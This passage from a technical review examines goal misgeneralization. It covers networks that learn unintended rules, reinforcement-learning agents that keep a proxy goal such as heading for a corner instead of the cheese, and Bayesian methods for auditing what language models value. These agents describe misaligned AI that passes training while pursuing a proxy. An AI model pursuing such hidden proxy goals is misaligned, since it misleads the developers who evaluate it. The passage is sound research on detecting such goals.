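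In a second task, Li and colleagues trained 79 small language models to turn statements into questions. All the models had the same settings, so they could be told apart only by their weights. In the training data, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does". The presence of an attention head that attends to the main auxiliary on ordinary sentences predicted which models would move that auxiliary on new sentences, with a ranking score of 0.76.

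The attention patterns are used to predict which rule a particular network has found, whereas Wang and Murfet tried to change which rule training tends to find. An LLC estimated on ordinary strings could in principle also predict a network's rule, much as local volume distinguished poisoned image classifiers from normal ones. Wang and Murfet measured the LLCs of 15 bracket networks but didn't test how well the values distinguish networks that follow one rule from those that follow the other.

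### Prediction without a causal role

A hierarchical head can predict the Nested rule without helping to apply it. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. Scores then fell in networks whose heads attended to violations in the held-out strings, as expected if those heads help to apply the rule. Scores rose in networks whose heads attended to the non-violations, so those heads had been hindering the rule they predicted. In the question task, disabling the predictive heads made almost no difference.

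The reversal appears only when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on the held-out strings. When they classify heads by behaviour on ordinary strings, disabling attention tends to lower the score for both types. A quarter of the heads that follow the second pattern on ordinary strings switch to attending to violations on the held-out ones.

Spreading these heads' attention evenly lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and held-out strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A developer who tested the heads only on ordinary strings might therefore conclude that they hardly matter, although some strongly affect how the network treats held-out strings.

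## Reinforcement-learning agents with rival goals

Unlike the bracket networks, which learned rules for labelling strings, an agent in CoinRun or a maze learns a policy, which gives a probability for each action in each situation. Researchers then explain the policy by attributing a goal to the agent. This changes the problem in three ways.

First, the data depend on the policy, so there is no fixed dataset D. Second, reward is not a likelihood. Changing the coin's reward from 1 to 10 leaves the best policy unchanged, but probability theory doesn't determine how much more the larger reward should count as evidence. Third, many policies can achieve the same goal. A mouse crossing an open 11 × 11 grid from one corner to the opposite one can take any of 184,756 shortest paths, and computing the evidence for "go to the far corner" requires summing over the regions of weight space for all of them.

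### Regret in place of log-likelihood

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, deal with the first two problems by building a posterior out of *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable return. (The return is the total reward in an episode, with later rewards discounted.) They borrow a convention from control theory that makes the probability of an outcome proportional to e^(−cost), and use regret as the cost. The generalized posterior over weights w is then

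p(w | D) ∝ exp(−nβG(w)) p(w)

where n is the number of episodes, G(w) is the estimated average regret of the policy with weights w, and β is a constant that sets how much a unit of regret counts. The researchers mostly set β to 1. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as multiplying β by 10, so the odds between two goals depend on a choice of scale that ordinary Bayesian evidence doesn't involve.

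The estimate of G(w) has to use episodes that other policies produced, usually earlier versions of the same agent. The researchers correct for this by reweighting each episode's regret. If the policy that produced an episode took its actions with probability 0.5, and the policy under evaluation would take them with probability 0.1, the episode's regret counts for a fifth as much. The calculation needs only the two policies' action probabilities, because the environment's probabilities cancel.

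They prove that the free energy formula carries over. For a region U around a local minimum u of the regret,

F(U) ≈ nβG(u) + λ log n

with smaller terms left out, where λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), now computed from the regret instead of the loss. With β at 1, the posterior again switches from the simpler policy to the better one once n/log n exceeds the gap in LLC divided by the gap in regret.

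The theorem requires that no possible episode does better than the best expected return from its starting point. Deterministic games satisfy this if the network can represent an optimal policy. A slot machine doesn't, because a lucky spin pays more than the best expected return. Local minima that aren't optimal must meet a further condition. A proxy with some regret is such a minimum, so someone would have to check the condition before applying the formula to it.

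### A mouse that learns in stages

To test the theory, Elliott and colleagues trained a convolutional network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese in an open grid. In their main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of levels and could be anywhere in the other 60%. During training, the network tended to keep one policy for a long time and then change quickly to another. The table gives the average LLC estimates over 25 runs.

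| Stage | What the mouse does | Estimated LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each transition the regret fell sharply and the LLC rose sharply, as the theory predicts. The weights grew steadily, without steps, so the LLC wasn't simply tracking their size. The researchers also tested whether the LLC was a linear function of regret, using the 23 runs that showed all three stages, and rejected this (p ≈ 0.0001). During stage 3 the LLC drifted down while the policy hardly changed, which suggests that the network was developing simpler ways to do the same thing.

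Stage 2 is close to the proxy goal "go to the corner". In the run the researchers illustrate, the mouse was still in this stage after about 2,000 training steps. A developer who stopped training then would have had a misaligned agent.

The evidence on timing is more mixed. Lowering the discount on future rewards reduces the reward lost to wasted moves, so it should shrink the regret gap and delay the switch from stage 1 to stage 2. Halving the discount from 2% to 1% per move did delay the switch, by about 755 training steps according to the researchers' fitted formula. The researchers also expected more varied cheese positions to strengthen the incentive to leave stage 1, but in the same formula, raising the share of varied levels from 40% to 60% delays the switch by about 138 steps.

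Taken literally, the formula also predicts the switch far too early. The LLC gap between stages 2 and 3 is about 203. If the regret gap is 0.1 and β is 1, the posterior should switch after roughly 20,000 episodes. Each training step used 9,600 episodes, so the switch should come at the second or third step. At step 2,000, after about 19 million episodes, the mouse was still heading for the corner.

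Some of this discrepancy could come from the LLC estimates, which measure sensitivity at one chosen scale, and a much smaller β would remove it. But the posterior and the training method also differ in a more basic way. The regret formula uses the best achievable return in each level, so an episode in which the mouse misses the cheese counts against every policy likely to repeat it. The agent was trained with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that multiplies each update by the reward that followed, so an episode with no reward produces no update. The mouse therefore learns to get cheese that is outside the corner only from episodes in which it happens to get some.

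Elliott and colleagues claim only the qualitative predictions, and they call the relationship between their posterior and gradient training an open problem. The experiment supports the order of stages they predicted, but it gives little reason to trust a forecast of when an agent will stop pursuing a proxy.

### Policies that look identical on the sampled levels

An appendix to the study addresses the problem of ambiguous training data more closely. The researchers re-estimated the trained networks' LLCs using only levels with the cheese in the corner. On these levels the stage 2 and stage 3 policies both have zero regret, so the return is the same for a mouse that seeks the corner and one that seeks the cheese.

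The LLC could often detect the change. In many runs it spiked, or its slope changed abruptly, when the mouse went from stage 2 to stage 3. This makes sense if a network that finds the cheese and walks to it depends on more finely tuned weights than one that always walks to the same place, even when both end up in the same corner.

However, the estimates were much noisier than before, both within and between runs. A spike also shows only that something changed during training. A developer with one finished network and no record of its training would have a single noisy number, with no established value for either goal to compare it with. These agents had also trained on many levels with the cheese elsewhere, which is why they reached stage 3. The method is promising for noticing that an agent's goal may have changed when its performance hasn't, but it doesn't yet identify the goal.

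### How rare distinguishing levels can be

The grid was a simplified version of a maze from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who proved that a proxy-seeking policy can pass training if distinguishing levels are rare enough. To measure how rare that is in practice, they trained agents on fixed mixtures containing from zero to 10% distinguishing levels, with a further comparison at 100%, and then tested them on distinguishing levels.

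| Environment | Proxy goal | Share at which ordinary training avoided the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner of a maze | Go to the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | About 10% |

In CoinRun, 2% was enough to greatly reduce the failure, so no single percentage can be relied on across environments. The dish result is surprising because the researchers had deliberately made the proxy easy to detect. The dish's position filled six of the network's nine input channels, while the cheese's filled only one. Cruz and colleagues' results with language models suggest that it should be hard to train a network out of using such an easily extracted feature.

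To show that the failing agents were pursuing the proxy and weren't just incompetent, the researchers measured three returns. The true return on ordinary levels was high for nearly every training mixture, but the true return on distinguishing levels fell once those levels' share of training dropped below the threshold. As it fell, the proxy return on the same levels rose, although the agents never received proxy reward in training. The keys task had no clean proxy reward to compute, so the researchers counted the keys the mouse was carrying. The test levels had only three chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys had collected more than it could use.

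They then tried replacing the fixed mixture with an adversary that picks levels where the agent's regret is high, aiming for a policy that minimizes worst-case expected regret. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum then has regret of at most ε under any distribution of levels, even one made up entirely of distinguishing levels. This guarantee is much stronger than any the evidence provides, and no one has to identify the proxy in advance, because regret depends only on the true reward.

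The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see everything. Suppose two levels look the same but need opposite moves, and no policy can get its regret below 0.3 on both. A policy with a regret of 0.3 on some other level, where zero was possible, still counts as optimal in the worst case.

Practical versions worked well, but not always. When 1% of the corner-maze levels were distinguishing, all the regret-based methods avoided the proxy, while ordinary training did not. The strongest method, which made edited copies of high-regret levels and calculated the best possible return exactly, avoided it in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But when that method estimated the best return from the agent's own past scores, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. That estimate is too low on levels where the agent has never done well, so its regret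 there appears to be zero.

The approach also needs a reward that is correct in rare situations and a way to generate those situations. When the original mixture had no distinguishing levels, the approach succeeded only if the edits could create some.

### Two accounts of the same threshold

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem and the free energy formula both explain why rare distinguishing levels may not be enough, but they differ in what sets the threshold. In the theorem it is the shortfall in reward that training tolerates. Complexity plays no part, and neither does the amount of data. In the free energy formula, the regret gap is roughly the share of distinguishing levels times the reward the proxy loses on each, and the threshold share falls as training continues:

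threshold share ≈ (LLC gap × log n) / (n × loss per distinguishing level)

For the corner-maze experiment, which ran for at least 1.5 million episodes, the formula gives a threshold of 0.4% or less, assuming β is 1, the loss is 0.5 per level and the LLC gap is 203, the value from the open grid. The observed threshold was about 10%. The comparison is rough because the LLC gap comes from a different training set-up, but the error is in the same direction as in the timing calculation. In both cases, agents kept the proxy goal when the posterior would have favoured the intended one. In the dish environment, training for substantially longer made agents slightly more robust, which fits the formula better than it fits a fixed tolerance.

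In the formula's terms, the adversary raises the proxy's regret by showing the agent more levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, but it doesn't make the intended goal any simpler. It therefore changes the trade-off through fit, whereas Wang and Murfet's choice of bracket strings changed it through complexity.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

So far the posterior has been over weights. *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* puts it over reward functions instead, and computes the odds between goals directly from what an agent does:

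p(R | D) ∝ p(D | R) p(R)

Here D is a record of the agent's behaviour and R is a possible reward function. Calculating the likelihood p(D | R) requires a model of how an agent with goal R would act. Suppose an agent makes the best move for its goal 95% of the time and the other available move 5% of the time. When the same move is best for both "go right" and "get the coin", it is equally probable under either goal, so the odds don't change however many such moves the agent makes. If the agent goes right when the coin is behind it, the odds of "go right" over "get the coin" are multiplied by 19. Two such moves multiply them by 361.

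If the agent makes the best move only 60% of the time, each move shifts the odds by 1.5 to 1, and it takes about 15 moves to get as far. That number depends on how competent we assume the agent to be, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed we can't infer from behaviour alone.

Researchers have recently applied the method to language models. *X-KD* (2026) uses it in distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, and notes that the exact posterior is intractable, so practical versions maximize a lower bound. In *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), Bou, Patel and colleagues use it to audit what a model has learned to value. They trained language models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, to avoid toxic text, using reinforcement learning with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward by comparing the trained model's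 continuations of a prompt with the original model's.

Their reward function is a weighted sum of features, θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is a fixed numerical summary of the text o taken from the model itself. The probability that the trained model's text o⁺ is preferable to the original's text o⁻ is

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = σ(α θ·[φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)])

where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1 and α is a fixed constant. The weights θ start with a Gaussian prior. The researchers split the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

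The recovered reward picked out the trained model's text in 75% of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for one with 8 billion. When the researchers trained a fresh copy of the smaller model on a reward from round two or later, toxicity fell about as much as it had with the real classifier. When they used the reward from round one, the model learned to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which aren't toxic but don't continue the preceding text. A reward can fit much of a model's behaviour and still describe its goal poorly, and training a model on that reward is one way to detect this.

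The posterior variance of the inferred reward also helped flag altered prompts. When the researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, the variance separated these from the normal ones with a ranking score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. A toxicity score alone reached about 0.55 to 0.58.

Bou and colleagues also argue that the posterior narrowed over the rounds, and that this shows the ambiguity about the goal was shrinking. That inference is much less secure, because their approximation treats the uncertainty in each weight as independent. If two features always change together in the data, such as politeness and the absence of swearing, the data determine only the sum of their weights and leave open which of the two the model values. In a Gaussian example where each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the data contribute a precision of 99 to the sum, the true posterior variance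 of the difference between the weights is still 2, the same as before any data. The independent approximation gives 0.02, which would make the researchers confident about which feature the model values when the data can't distinguish between them.

Another reason for caution is that the posterior was much narrower after five rounds of inference than after one, with nearly the same accuracy. Exact Bayesian inference gives the same final posterior whether or not the data is split into rounds. So if both versions used the same data, the extra narrowing came from the approximation, perhaps because five rounds also meant five times as many optimization steps.

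### Whether a goal is there to be found

All of this assumes that an agent has a goal to identify. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that it may not, and that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their main objection to behavioural methods is that behaviour does not determine how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this cheese or any cheese, to eat it now or to keep it for later, or just to stop being hungry. Adding a condition to a goal always produces another goal, which often fits the same behaviour. They also point out that if there is no cheese in the maze, every policy is equally good at getting it, so a mouse wandering at random looks like an optimal cheese-seeker.

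A Bayesian can easily handle the second problem. If every action is equally good under a goal, observing the actions doesn't change the odds of that goal relative to random movement. Granularity is a more serious problem, because the prior has to divide its probability among endless refinements of each goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue against methods that look inside a network, because very different internal states can implement the same goal and part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese while representing only something yellow. To support the first argument, they trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and used a second classifier to predict each network's task from its raw weights. Neither this classifier nor a more flexible, non-linear version did better than chance.

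This result is narrower than it appears. Each task was to separate two clouds of points, which were in different places for the two tasks. If the tasks require different boundaries, you could identify a network's task by running it on points where the boundaries disagree. If one boundary solves both tasks, the networks may have learned the same function, in which case there is no difference in goal to find in their weights.

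Using raw weights also makes the goal unnecessarily hard to detect. For example, a network might multiply its input by a and then by b, with the first task needing a positive product and the second a negative one. Depending on the random start, training on the first task could produce weights of 2 and 3 or of −2 and −3, and training on the second could produce 2 and −3 or −2 and 3. Both weights average zero for both tasks, so a linear classifier reading a and b separately can't tell the tasks apart, although the sign of their product would distinguish them. A non-linear classifier could learn to multiply, but this gets much harder with many weights and only 1,000 examples. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure may reflect the classifiers they used, though they think the deeper reason is that networks don't encode goals directly.

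The 1,000 networks show that a generic classifier can fail to find a task in unprocessed weights, but not that a network's internals contain no information about its goal. The bracket networks are evidence against that broader conclusion, because their attention patterns predicted which rule they had learned. The researchers got those patterns by running the networks on inputs, though, and they knew what kind of structure to look for.

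The granularity objection does apply to the mouse in the open grid. Elliott and colleagues had to distinguish a mouse that heads for the corner regardless of the cheese from one that heads for the corner but passes through the cheese when it can. The second policy, like the CoinRun agent's, fits more than one goal. The researchers avoided the question by defining each stage as a set of policies, which was enough to predict where the mouse would go.
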